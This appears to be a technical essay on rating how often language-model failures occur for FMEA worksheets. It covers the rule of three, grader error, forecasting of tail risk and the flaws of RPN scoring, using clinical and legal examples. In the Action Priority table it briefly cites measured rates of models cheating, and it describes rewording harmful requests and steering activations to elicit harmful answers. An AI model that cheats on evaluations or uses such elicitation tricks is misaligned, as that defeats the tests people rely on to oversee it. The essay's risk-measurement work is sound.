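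A team that has only the ratings can convert each one back to a rate, using the middle of its band on the logarithmic axis, then average those rates by traffic and rate the result. The middle is within a factor of two of any rate in the band, except in the open-ended lowest band. For the two halves of traffic above, the middles of bands 9 and 2 are 12.6% and about 1 in 126,000. Their mean is 6.3%, which is close to the true 5% and gets the same rating, 8. Crump's more basic advice is to avoid grouping the data whenever possible, and a team that has measured p needs only an extra column to follow it.

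Teams also average ratings to settle disagreements. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* advises that if one member says 2 and another says 6, the rating should be 4. Here the two members are estimating the same rate, so the geometric mean is easier to defend. It is a sensible central guess if people tend to misjudge rates by a factor, too high as often as too low. But if one member is right and the other wrong, and each is equally likely to be right, the expected rate is the arithmetic mean. On the ten-row table that is about 1 in 1,000, eight times the rate in the middle of band 4. The two estimates also differ by a factor of about 250, so the members probably have different failures or exposure units in mind, which averaging would conceal.

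### One score for frequency and severity

Some scores leave out more than the position within a band. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) score eight kinds of harm from medical language models from 0 to 10, separately for patients and clinicians, weighting prevalence and severity equally. For misinformation and hallucination, they cite rates from about 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% on open-ended clinical cases, and give scores of 8 for patients and 7 for clinicians.

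On the ten-row table, an error rate of 1% gets a 7, 2% gets an 8 and 60% gets a 10. Moëll and Sand Aronsson use the higher-risk setting wherever studies disagree. This is cautious, but it gives a note-taking tool and an open-ended medical adviser the same score, even though their error rates differ by a factor of 30 or more. They also recommend that hospitals separate low-risk uses, such as drafting noncritical notes, from high-risk ones, such as diagnosis without a clinician, but a hospital could not do this with the single score.

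A reader also cannot recover the error rate from the score, because Moëll and Sand Aronsson do not publish its two components or the formula. If the score were a plain average of two ten-point ratings, an 8 could come from a prevalence of 10 and a severity of 6, or the reverse. On the ten-row table, an occurrence rating of 10 means more than 25%, while a 6 means 0.1% to 0.4%. The patient and clinician scores use the same hallucination rates, so the one-point difference between them presumably reflects how much harm the errors do. An FMEA team that copied the 8 into its O column would count severity twice, because S has its own column.

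The same scale also covers harms that have no error rate. Privacy gets the highest score for patients, a 9, and the evidence is that breaches exposed 133 million US health records in 2023. That figure counts records exposed for any reason and doesn't give a frequency per use of a language model. Unclear legal liability gets a 4 for patients and an 8 for clinicians, and the evidence is that liability is still being debated.

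A single number also makes its source hard to check. Moëll and Sand Aronsson cite Asgari and colleagues for both ends of the hallucination range. In that study, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, which matches the low end, but 60% appears in the main text only as a boundary between two likelihood categories. Rates that high do exist elsewhere. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) give a published range of 1.47% to 61.6% and attribute the spread to task difficulty and evaluation method. Differences in the exposure unit may also contribute, since the 1.47% is a rate per sentence.

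Moëll and Sand Aronsson state that their scores are ordinal, not interval, and are meant to set priorities rather than quantify risk precisely. It is reasonable to use such scores to decide which harms a hospital should discuss first. But they could easily have printed the prevalence, its unit and the severity beside each score, which would have let readers distinguish the note-taking tool from the medical adviser.

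## How much testing does a rating need?

A team needs 11 test queries without a failure to show that a failure rates 9 or lower on the ten-row table, and about 750,000 to show that it rates 1. If failures occur, about ten are enough to narrow the rating to one or two values.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a team draws n independent queries from the traffic that the worksheet row describes, and none of them fails. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

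(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent queries finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If p were any higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A claim of at most one failure in a million therefore needs about 3 million queries with no failures. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. At 95% confidence, it becomes 4.7 if the test finds one failure and 6.3 if it finds two.

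| To show that O is at most | Upper limit, failures per million | Clean queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 251,000 | 11 |
| 8 | 63,100 | 46 |
| 7 | 15,800 | 188 |
| 6 | 3,980 | 751 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 251 | 11,900 |
| 3 | 63.1 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 189,000 |
| 1 | 3.98 | 752,000 |

Each step down the scale takes about four times as many queries. A rating of 1 on the older FMEA table, which stands for a failure rate of 1 in 1,500,000, would take 4.5 million queries.

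A model can fail this test even if p is low enough for the rating. If p is exactly at the limit, the test has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. For a 90% chance, p has to be about 28 times lower than the limit. A team that expects p to be closer to the limit than that should plan a larger test that allows one or two failures. For a rating of 1, a test that allows one failure takes about 1.2 million queries.

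When testing finds no failures, the team should enter the rating for the upper limit. For example, 3,000 queries without a failure support a rating of 5, while a rating of 1 would require 250 times as many failure-free queries.

### When a test finds failures

If failures are rare and independent, the number of failures k in a test approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the natural logarithm of the estimated rate has a standard error of about 1/√k. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so its upper end is e^(3.92/√k) times its lower end. Setting this equal to the band ratio r and solving for k gives the number of failures at which the interval is as wide as one band:

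k ≈ (3.92 / ln r)²

The exact Poisson interval is somewhat wider, especially for small counts.

| Band ratio | Failures needed, by the formula | Exact 95% interval for that count | Upper end ÷ lower end | Failures needed, exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.45 to 15.8 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 21.9 to 45.2 | 2.06 | 35 |

A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* provides a check on the middle row. It gives an exact confidence interval for 10 failures in 10,000 samples, a rate of 1 in 1,000. The lower end is 4.8 in 10,000. The upper end should be 18 in 10,000, but the printed figure is ten times too small.

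With ten failures, the interval is about as wide as a band on the ten-row table, so it usually crosses a limit and covers two ratings. For an even chance of fitting inside one band, the interval can be at most half as wide as the band on the logarithmic axis, which takes about 35 failures.

If the legal research assistant invents 1 citation in 2,000 answers, the team would need about 20,000 answers to see ten invented citations. The interval would then run from 240 to 920 per million, which covers nearly all of the band for 5 and a small part of the band for 4. The team could reasonably stop there, since another 50,000 answers would do little except settle whether the overlap with 4 matters.

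### Three clinical studies from 2026

In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026) asked five chatbots the same 24 questions about acute pancreatitis, once each. Two gastroenterologists checked the answers for hallucinations, and a third settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 16 of the 120 answers, but none in the 24 from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

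For 24 clean answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5%, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking's result is therefore compatible with every rating from 1 to 9 on the ten-row table. The study's data distinguish GPT-5.4 Thinking from DeepSeek-V3.2, which hallucinated in 9 of 24 answers (95% interval 19% to 59%), but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3, which had one hallucination each.

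Even the 11.7% applies only to this mix of questions. Jiang and colleagues spread the questions evenly across six topics to include uncommon but dangerous situations, and did not weight them by how often patients ask them.

The second study, *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used harder material. It tested six models on 54 difficult cases from a Beijing emergency department, three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 3 or lower on any of them counted as a failure. On the rare-disease cases, Gemini 3 Pro failed in 4 of 66 answers (6.1%, 95% interval 2.4% to 14.6%). That interval covers ratings 8 and 9 on the ten-row table and 7, 8 and 9 on the older one.

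The interval is also too narrow, because the 66 answers came from only 22 cases. If a team asks each question m times and the answers to one question have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For a given model, differences between cases accounted for about a quarter of the variation in total scores. If failures are correlated to the same degree, the 66 answers are worth about 44, and the interval widens to between 2% and 17%.

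Repeated runs did show that a model can answer the same case safely in one run and dangerously in another. One patient seemed to have had a stroke but had a torn aorta, for which anti-clotting drugs can be fatal. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each handled the case correctly twice and recommended such drugs once. Of the 34 case-model pairs that produced any dangerous answer, 31 did so in only one or two of the three runs. Repeating questions is a good way to find the risky ones, but a team estimating p learns more from the same number of answers to different questions.

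Dangerous answers were so rare that the occurrence ratings are imprecise. DeepSeek R1 gave 2 dangerous answers in 162 (1.2%), with an interval of 0.3% to 4.4%, which covers ratings 6 to 8. GPT-5.1 gave 12 in 162 (7.4%), with an interval of 4.3% to 12.5%, which covers ratings 8 and 9. Liu and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about groups of models. The two safest models had a combined rate of 1.5%, compared with 6.0% for the other four.

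The Geneva study is the closest of the three to an ordinary FMEA. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted FMECA, a version of FMEA that also formally ranks how critical each failure is. A panel of eight experts drew up a final list of 14 failure modes for machine-written clinical summaries and set five-point ordinal scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently annotated 36 discharge summaries in two rounds. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written the summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

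Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. Bednarczyk and colleagues list agreement assessments for only these three tasks, not for scoring occurrence. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100.

The sample was large enough for its purpose, which was to test whether reviewers could use the framework, but it is much too small for rating rare failures, wherever the five occurrence categories begin and end. A failure mode that never appears in 36 independent summaries could still have a rate of 8%, which is a 9 on the ten-row table. If summaries of the same patient tend to share errors, the evidence is closer to four independent observations, and the upper limit is closer to 53%.

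If a worksheet has 14 failure modes, each with a 95% limit, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the limits are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 51%. To be 95% confident that all 14 are high enough, a team can replace the 3 in the rule of three with 5.6.

### Estimating rates that are too low to count

A team that can't run hundreds of thousands of queries can still estimate a low error rate with a statistical model, but the estimate will depend on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

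*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model called HIP-LLM, in which reliability is the probability that a language model completes a specified number of future tasks without failure. The tasks follow an operational profile, a probability distribution over what users ask for.

The simplest model of this kind, which HIP-LLM extends, has one type of task. It starts from a prior, a distribution that represents what the team believes about the success rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start and all N test tasks succeed, the probability that the next M tasks all succeed is

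(N + 1) / (N + 1 + M)

After 3,000 clean queries, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is only about 50%. With this prior, the upper limit on p is also almost the same as under the rule of three, so the method does not yet support a noticeably lower error probability from the same number of queries.

HIP-LLM groups related tasks, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, and lets results for one inform the estimate for another. It also accepts prior knowledge as a range of priors instead of a single one, and reports the resulting range of answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. One prior gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. They report a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for their set of priors, but the priors they list produce 0.29 to 0.43.

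For rare failures, the prior can determine the rating. Suppose the legal research assistant answers 3,000 test queries without inventing a citation. If the team's prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in 10,000 earlier queries, the estimated rate is 1 in 13,000, which rates a 4. If the prior is equivalent to one failure in a million, the estimate is about 1 in a million, which rates a 1. The same test results support either rating, so the estimate is only as reliable as the reason for choosing the prior.

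HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session, which excludes long conversations and agents that carry information from one task to the next. It treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent of each other. Its results hold only for the chosen definition of failure and scoring method.

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A query that the model refuses on the first try may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fit a straight line to them on transformed axes, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

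Under this transformation, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

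Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the failure probability of the worst query among up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. An occurrence rating depends on the average failure probability over all queries, which is closer to what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. They forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 20), or about two ratings on the ten-row table.

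The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. The forecast relies on ten values, so a different sample of test queries can change it noticeably. The largest forecasts are for 500,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that a popular service receives. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

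*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses that last weakness with importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the altered model fails 20% of the time and each failure is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the original's failure rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size with 500 samples, where direct sampling would find 0.05 failures on average. It matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and also worked for hallucination on 20 leading questions.

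This method needs access to the model's weights, so most teams that buy a model as a service cannot use it. The altered model must also be able to produce every failure that the original can. The experiments covered only single-turn queries to models that do not reason before answering.

Its results also show why the FMEA team needs a representative sample of queries, however accurately it can measure the rate for each one. The researchers reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. The occurrence rating would have been 1 for the original wording and 9 for the rewording.

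Importance sampling has the better evidence for individual queries. Its estimates can also help predict the highest risk among untested queries. They did so reliably when the researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%, but the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues extends much further beyond the test set. A rating based on either method, or on an informative prior, should carry a label such as "forecast" so that nobody mistakes it for a count.

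### Errors in the grader

Large tests usually need an automatic grader, often another language model. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

As p approaches zero, m approaches f, so if a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, even a perfect model will get a 7 on the ten-row table.

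Missed failures distort the rating less than false alarms, which can inflate a low rate by any factor. A grader that catches only half of the failures halves the measured rate, a shift of half a band. It also doubles the testing required, because the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n), where s is the share of failures the grader catches.

For the research assistant, the grader could be a program that looks up each citation in a database of court decisions. If the database lacks 1 in 5,000 real decisions and an average answer cites five, the program would wrongly flag about 1 answer in 1,000, twice the true rate of invented citations. The measured rate would be 1 in 670, and O would be 6 instead of 5.

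A team that knows s and f can correct for them with p = (m − f) / (s − f), but f is itself uncertain. If the grader flags 10 of 10,000 answers known to be good, f could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the team can't use the correction to tell a p of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

It is usually better to have a person check every flagged answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers from Llama-3.1-70B as incorrect (4.7%), and an oncologist reviewed all 78 to judge which errors could affect a patient's care. The oncologist also reviewed 38 pairs in which the model answered one version of a question correctly and an equivalent version incorrectly.

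Checking the flagged answers removes false alarms but doesn't find failures that the grader missed. For common errors, checking a modest sample of the other answers is enough. If the oncologist had also checked 300 of the 1,586 answers that passed and found no errors, the true rate could have been at most about 5.6%, and O would still have been 8. For rare failures, this check requires nearly as much reading as having no automatic grader. To show that the grader misses no more than one failure per 10,000 passed answers, someone would have to read 30,000 of them.

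Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), GPT-5 and two radiologists judged whether 105 summaries were faithful to the original reports. The study measured agreement with macro F1, which is averaged over the rating categories and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.52 and 0.59 against the two radiologists, who scored 0.54 against each other. GPT-5 was about as good as a second expert, but with this much disagreement the error rate depends heavily on who does the grading.

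In the pancreatitis study, the two gastroenterologists' agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.606, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clear-cut failures are easier to agree on. In the study by Liu and colleagues, both emergency physicians independently confirmed 41 of the 44 dangerous answers. A narrow definition that two people can apply the same way, such as "cites a decision that does not exist", lets you measure lower rates than a broad one such as "misleading".

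### When the model changes

A count applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Liu and colleagues collected the models' answers between August and December 2025 and published in September 2026. By then, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded three of the models they tested. They describe any ranking of particular versions as provisional, and Jiang and colleagues likewise call their results snapshots.

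Model updates limit how low a rating a small organisation can support from its own use. The firm of 50 lawyers sends 250,000 queries a year, so it would need 12 years to collect 3 million. If the supplier updates the model every three months, each version handles only 62,500 of the firm's queries. If none of those queries produces an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 48 per million, which gives a rating of 3. To support a lower rating, the firm would need the supplier's larger tests or one of the forecasting methods.

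Counts from an earlier model version still have some value. Williams and colleagues measured rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT, and most changed by less than a factor of about two between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the rate for extremist content rose almost sixfold. A team can provisionally keep the old rating and run a smaller test to detect a large increase.

If a model invents citations in 1 of every 2,000 answers, a test of 5,000 answers would find 2.5 failures on average, or 10 if the rate had quadrupled. If the team reopens the rating whenever it finds six or more, it will catch a fourfold increase 93% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. Next to the rating, the worksheet should list the model version, the test dates, and the numbers of queries and failures, for example "10 failures in 20,000 answers". Anyone can then recalculate the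 interval or see that the count is out of date.

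## What goes wrong when the rating is multiplied into a risk priority number?

Multiplying O by S and D can put failures in the wrong order. When the ratings are logarithmic, the RPN ranks frequent mild failures and rare severe ones too low, and language models produce both kinds. Adding the ratings corrects this if S and D are logarithmic too.

### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the RPN as well documented and easy to apply but seriously flawed technically. One flaw is that teams multiply ordinal ratings as if they were quantities, although the product has no defined meaning. The other flaws are gaps in the scale, equal RPNs for very different failures, and a sensitivity to small changes that varies from row to row.

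Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, quantify these flaws. The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of the whole numbers in that range can occur, leaving 88% unused. The four highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of S, O and D.

Gaps between possible RPN values do little harm because a team uses the RPN only to rank failure modes, but ties matter more. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives an example in which two very different problems both have an RPN of 120. One is a threat to life with excellent detection (S 10, O 6, D 2), and the other is a problem that customers barely notice and the controls hardly ever catch (S 2, O 6, D 10).

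Changing O by one point changes the RPN by S × D. That is 48 points in the worksheet row for invented citations, where S is 8 and D is 6, but 4 points in a row where S and D are both 2. This difference is reasonable, since preventing a serious failure that escapes the controls is worth more than preventing a trivial one.

If severity and detection stay fixed, lowering O by one point reduces the RPN by the same amount whatever the starting value of O. On the ten-row logarithmic table, cutting the rate of invented citations from 40% to 10% lowers O from 10 to 9, and cutting it from 10 per million to 2.5 per million lowers O from 2 to 1. Both fixes lower the RPN by 48, although the first prevents 40,000 times as many failures.

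Ciani and colleagues point out that the RPN does not rise in proportion to how often a failure happens. With an S of 3 and a D of 5, raising O from 4 to 5 raises the RPN by a quarter, from 60 to 75, although the failure happens twice as often. That doubling is correct for the per-thousand table, but on the ten-row table the same change in O means the failure happens about four times as often.

### Why the product misranks logarithmic ratings

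The expected loss from a failure is the probability that it happens, times the probability that it goes undetected, times its cost. Consider two failures with the same chance of going undetected. Suppose that one point of S multiplies the cost c by the same ratio r by which one point of O multiplies p. Apart from rounding, p is then a constant times r^O, and c is a constant times r^S, so

p × c = constant × r^(O + S)

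The expected loss therefore depends only on the sum of O and S. The RPN depends on their product, which can be written as

O × S = ((O + S) / 2)² − ((O − S) / 2)²

For a fixed sum of the occurrence rating O and the severity rating S, their product is largest when the ratings are equal and shrinks as they move apart, even though every pair with the same sum has the same expected loss. For a sum of 11, the product is 30 for ratings of 5 and 6 but only 10 for ratings of 10 and 1.

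This penalty for unequal ratings can outweigh a real difference in risk. The three failures of the legal research assistant below are invented, and each has a D of 6. Each additional point of S means roughly four times the cost.

| Failure | Rate | O | S | RPN | O + S | Relative expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation in the wrong format | 1 in 10 | 9 | 2 | 108 | 11 | 4 |
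| Summary omits an important exception | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 150 | 10 | 1 |
| Answer reveals another client's secrets | 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 10 | 120 | 12 | 16 |

The omitted exception has the highest RPN but the lowest expected loss. The wrong format has four times the expected loss of the omitted exception, but its O × S is only 18, compared with 25 for the omitted exception. In the most extreme case, a failure with an O of 10 and an S of 1 has about 250 times the expected loss of one with an O of 4 and an S of 3, but its O × S is lower, at 10 compared with 12.

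Such reversals are uncommon if every combination of ratings is equally likely. The 100 combinations of O and S form 4,665 pairs with different sums, and the product reverses the order of only 188 of them (4%). In real worksheets, though, more severe failures probably tend to be rarer, because developers work hardest on them. Among the 28 combinations with a sum of 10, 11 or 12, which follow this pattern, the product reverses 56 of the 261 pairs with different sums (21%).

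The rates measured in ChatGPT fit that pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts about 87 times as often as unsafe help with self-harm. Most fabricated facts presumably do less damage than bad advice to someone in danger, though some can do serious damage too.

The proof assumes equal steps on both scales. If one point of S multiplies the cost by a ratio s that differs from r, the expected loss depends on O + w × S, where w is log(s) / log(r). For a fixed value of that sum, the RPN, O × S, is largest where O equals w × S. Unequal steps therefore change which combinations get the highest RPN, but they don't remove the bias.

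Multiplying the ratings would be correct if O were proportional to the probability of the failure and S to the loss it causes. O cannot be proportional to probability on a ten-point scale that has to cover six orders of magnitude. Most severity tables are in words, such as "loss of primary function", so nobody knows whether their steps are equal on any axis. With such a table, the proof cannot show which failures the RPN misranks, but the RPN still has no meaning as a measure of expected loss.

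### Adding the ratings instead

Braband and Griebel proposed adding the three ratings. *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept* presents the result as an "improved risk priority number" that rests on a sound model of risk and is as easy to use as the old one. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, added the method in 2018. The annexes of IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) list it as the "alternative risk priority number method", next to the ordinary RPN. According to Ciani and colleagues, the standard intends it for ratings on a logarithmic scale. The formula is

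ARPN = O + S + D

The ARPN takes all 28 whole numbers from 3 to 30, so it has no gaps, and changing any rating by one point always changes the ARPN by one. But it produces more ties, with as many as 75 combinations of ratings sharing a value, compared with 24 for the RPN. Ciani and colleagues consider these ties its main problem.

Most of that objection does not apply to logarithmic scales. Two failures with the same sum of ratings have roughly the same expected loss, so ranking them equally is roughly right. Rounding still hides some differences. If all three scales have a band ratio of 3.98, two failures with the same sum can differ in expected loss by a factor of up to 63. But if the true values are spread evenly and independently within their bands on a logarithmic axis, a failure with a sum one point higher has the higher expected loss 92% of the time, and one with a sum two points higher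 does 99.9% of the time.

The number of distinct values is a poor test of a score. Ciani and colleagues also describe an exponential version, 3^S + 3^O + 3^D, which has 220 distinct values and at most six combinations for each. Yet a failure that happens constantly, has no noticeable effect and almost never escapes the controls (O 10, S 1, D 1) scores 59,055, which is higher than the 59,049 for a failure rated 9 on all three. Taking the logarithm of the finished RPN doesn't help either. It compresses the scale to 0 to 3 but leaves every failure in the same order, because the team has already multiplied the ratings.

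The ARPN requires a suitable detection rating (D). In the foundry study's detection table, a D of 6 covers escape rates of only 46 to 55%, so the highest rate is just 1.2 times the lowest. If a better citation checker reduced the escape rate from 50% to 45%, D would fall by one point, and the ARPN would fall as much as it would for a fourfold cut in the failure rate. The team can avoid this mismatch by applying the ten-row formula to the escape probability. A checker that misses half of the invented citations then gets a D of 10, and one that misses 5% gets an 8.

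Each step in the severity rating, S, must also multiply the cost of a failure by a fixed ratio. If that ratio is 3.98, a failure rated 10 costs about 250,000 times as much as one rated 1. If a failure rated 1 costs $10 of a lawyer's time, one rated 10 costs $2.5 million. A team whose severity steps have a different ratio can multiply each rating by its band width in decades (the base-10 logarithm of its step ratio) before adding. A team that doesn't know how much cost rises with each severity step has no better reason to add S than to multiply by it.

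Some people will object that a loss of $2.5 million is more than 250,000 times as bad as a loss of $10. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that any risk score has to include how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes, as well as their probability and size. Wall models this feeling about a loss as its size raised to a power, and studies typically find powers between 0.5 and 0.8. These powers make large losses count for less than in proportion to their size. A cautious team could instead choose a power above 1, which makes large losses count for more. The additive score works with either choice, because taking the logarithm turns the power into a weight on S. With a power of 1.5, for example, the team would add O + 1.5 × S + D.

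Ciani and colleagues recommend five or fewer levels for each rating, partly because the failure rates of components in one system usually differ by only a few orders of magnitude. For language models, five levels spread across six orders of magnitude would each cover a 16-fold range of error probabilities, which is coarse for failures that a team has counted.

### Rankings that are worse than chance

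Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying the ratings. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, reports that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer.

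Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how risk matrices can mislead. Their example is a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity, applied to hazards whose frequency always equals a constant minus their severity. The matrix rates a hazard "high" if both are high, "low" if both are low and "medium" otherwise.

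If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75 and the boundary on both axes is 0.5, the "low" hazards have frequencies and severities between 0.25 and 0.5. Their risk (frequency times severity) is between 0.125 and 0.141. Every "medium" hazard has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its risk is below 0.125. All the medium hazards are therefore less risky than all the low ones, and ranking them at random would be more accurate.

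In Cox's example, the scales are linear and the true risk is the product of frequency and severity. The middling hazards are the riskiest, but the risk matrix ranks them lowest. An RPN calculated from logarithmic ratings makes the opposite mistake. The true risk then depends on the sum of the ratings, but the RPN multiplies them and ranks the middling failures highest. Both errors appear when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Cox warns, in an extract that Wolters Kluwer reprints, that such correlation "may be common in practice". Vatanpour and colleagues also expect it, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rarer.

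Vatanpour and colleagues tested the theory on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada, using figures from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from 0.8 per million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, to 90% for the Epstein-Barr virus, which is about the same range as for language-model failures. The team assigned each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 and placed all 12 on a matrix with tenfold bands. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81.

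The matrix did not rank any of the real infections in the wrong order, although its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Wrong rankings appeared only after Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial hazards in the middle of the range. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope for these data.

We can also use their figures to compare multiplying the ratings with adding them. We number the six frequency levels from 1 to 6 and the five severity levels from 1 to 5, then score each infection both ways.

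| Infection | Frequency level | Severity level | Product | Sum | Frequency × severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TT virus | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| HIV | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Hepatitis B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.01 |

On these figures, HIV has ten times the risk of hepatitis B and TT virus has 300 times, but the product ranks hepatitis B above HIV and level with TT virus. Across all 12 infections, the product puts six of the 66 pairs in the wrong order, and the sum puts none. The comparison somewhat favours the sum because the severities are exact powers of ten. Hepatitis B still clearly shows the bias from the proof, in which the product ranks two middling levels above one extreme and one low level.

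### The Action Priority table

The 2019 AIAG & VDA handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP), a lookup table. Gray explains that the table rates each of the 1,000 combinations of S, O and D as high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to S and the least to D. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why the current ones are sufficient. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team may act. Barsalou notes that SAE International's 2021 standard allows either AP or the RPN.

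Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page for FMEA software, reproduces the whole table, which combines the ten occurrence ratings into five groups. The rates below are those that fall in each group when a team takes O from the older table, using Carlson's rounding rule, or from the ten-row table. The last column sorts the measured rates given earlier into these groups by their ten-row ratings.

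| O | Older table | Ten-row table | Measured rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–10 | above 5% | above 1.6% | Cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), easy questions not answered consistently (14.2%), wrong answers to easy questions (2–4%) |
| 6–7 | 0.25% to 5% | 0.1% to 1.6% | Cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), fabricated facts (0.32%), disallowed sexual content (0.11%) |
| 4–5 | 67 to 2,500 per million | 63 to 1,000 per million | Help with non-violent crime (114 per million) |
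| 2–3 | 0.67 to 67 per million | 4 to 63 per million | Extremist content from GPT-5.2 (8 per million) |
| 1 | up to 0.67 per million | up to 4 per million | None |

The top group includes error rates of both 2% and 62.8%. For the most severe failures, an even wider range of rates gets the same priority. If S is 9 or 10 and D is at least 2, every O of 4 or more has a high priority. On the ten-row table, that covers every rate from 63 per million to 100%, a 16,000-fold range. This is defensible for deciding whether to act, since a failure that endangers lives needs attention at any of those rates, but it doesn't help decide which of several such failures to fix first.

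The bottom group is more dangerous. An occurrence rating of 1 always gives a low priority, even when severity and detection are both rated 10. With those same severity and detection ratings, lowering occurrence from 2 to 1 changes the priority from high directly to low, skipping medium.

Cox showed that a risk matrix should not have a highest-priority cell sharing an edge with a lowest-priority cell, because some points just inside the low cell would then carry more risk than some points just inside the high one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument.

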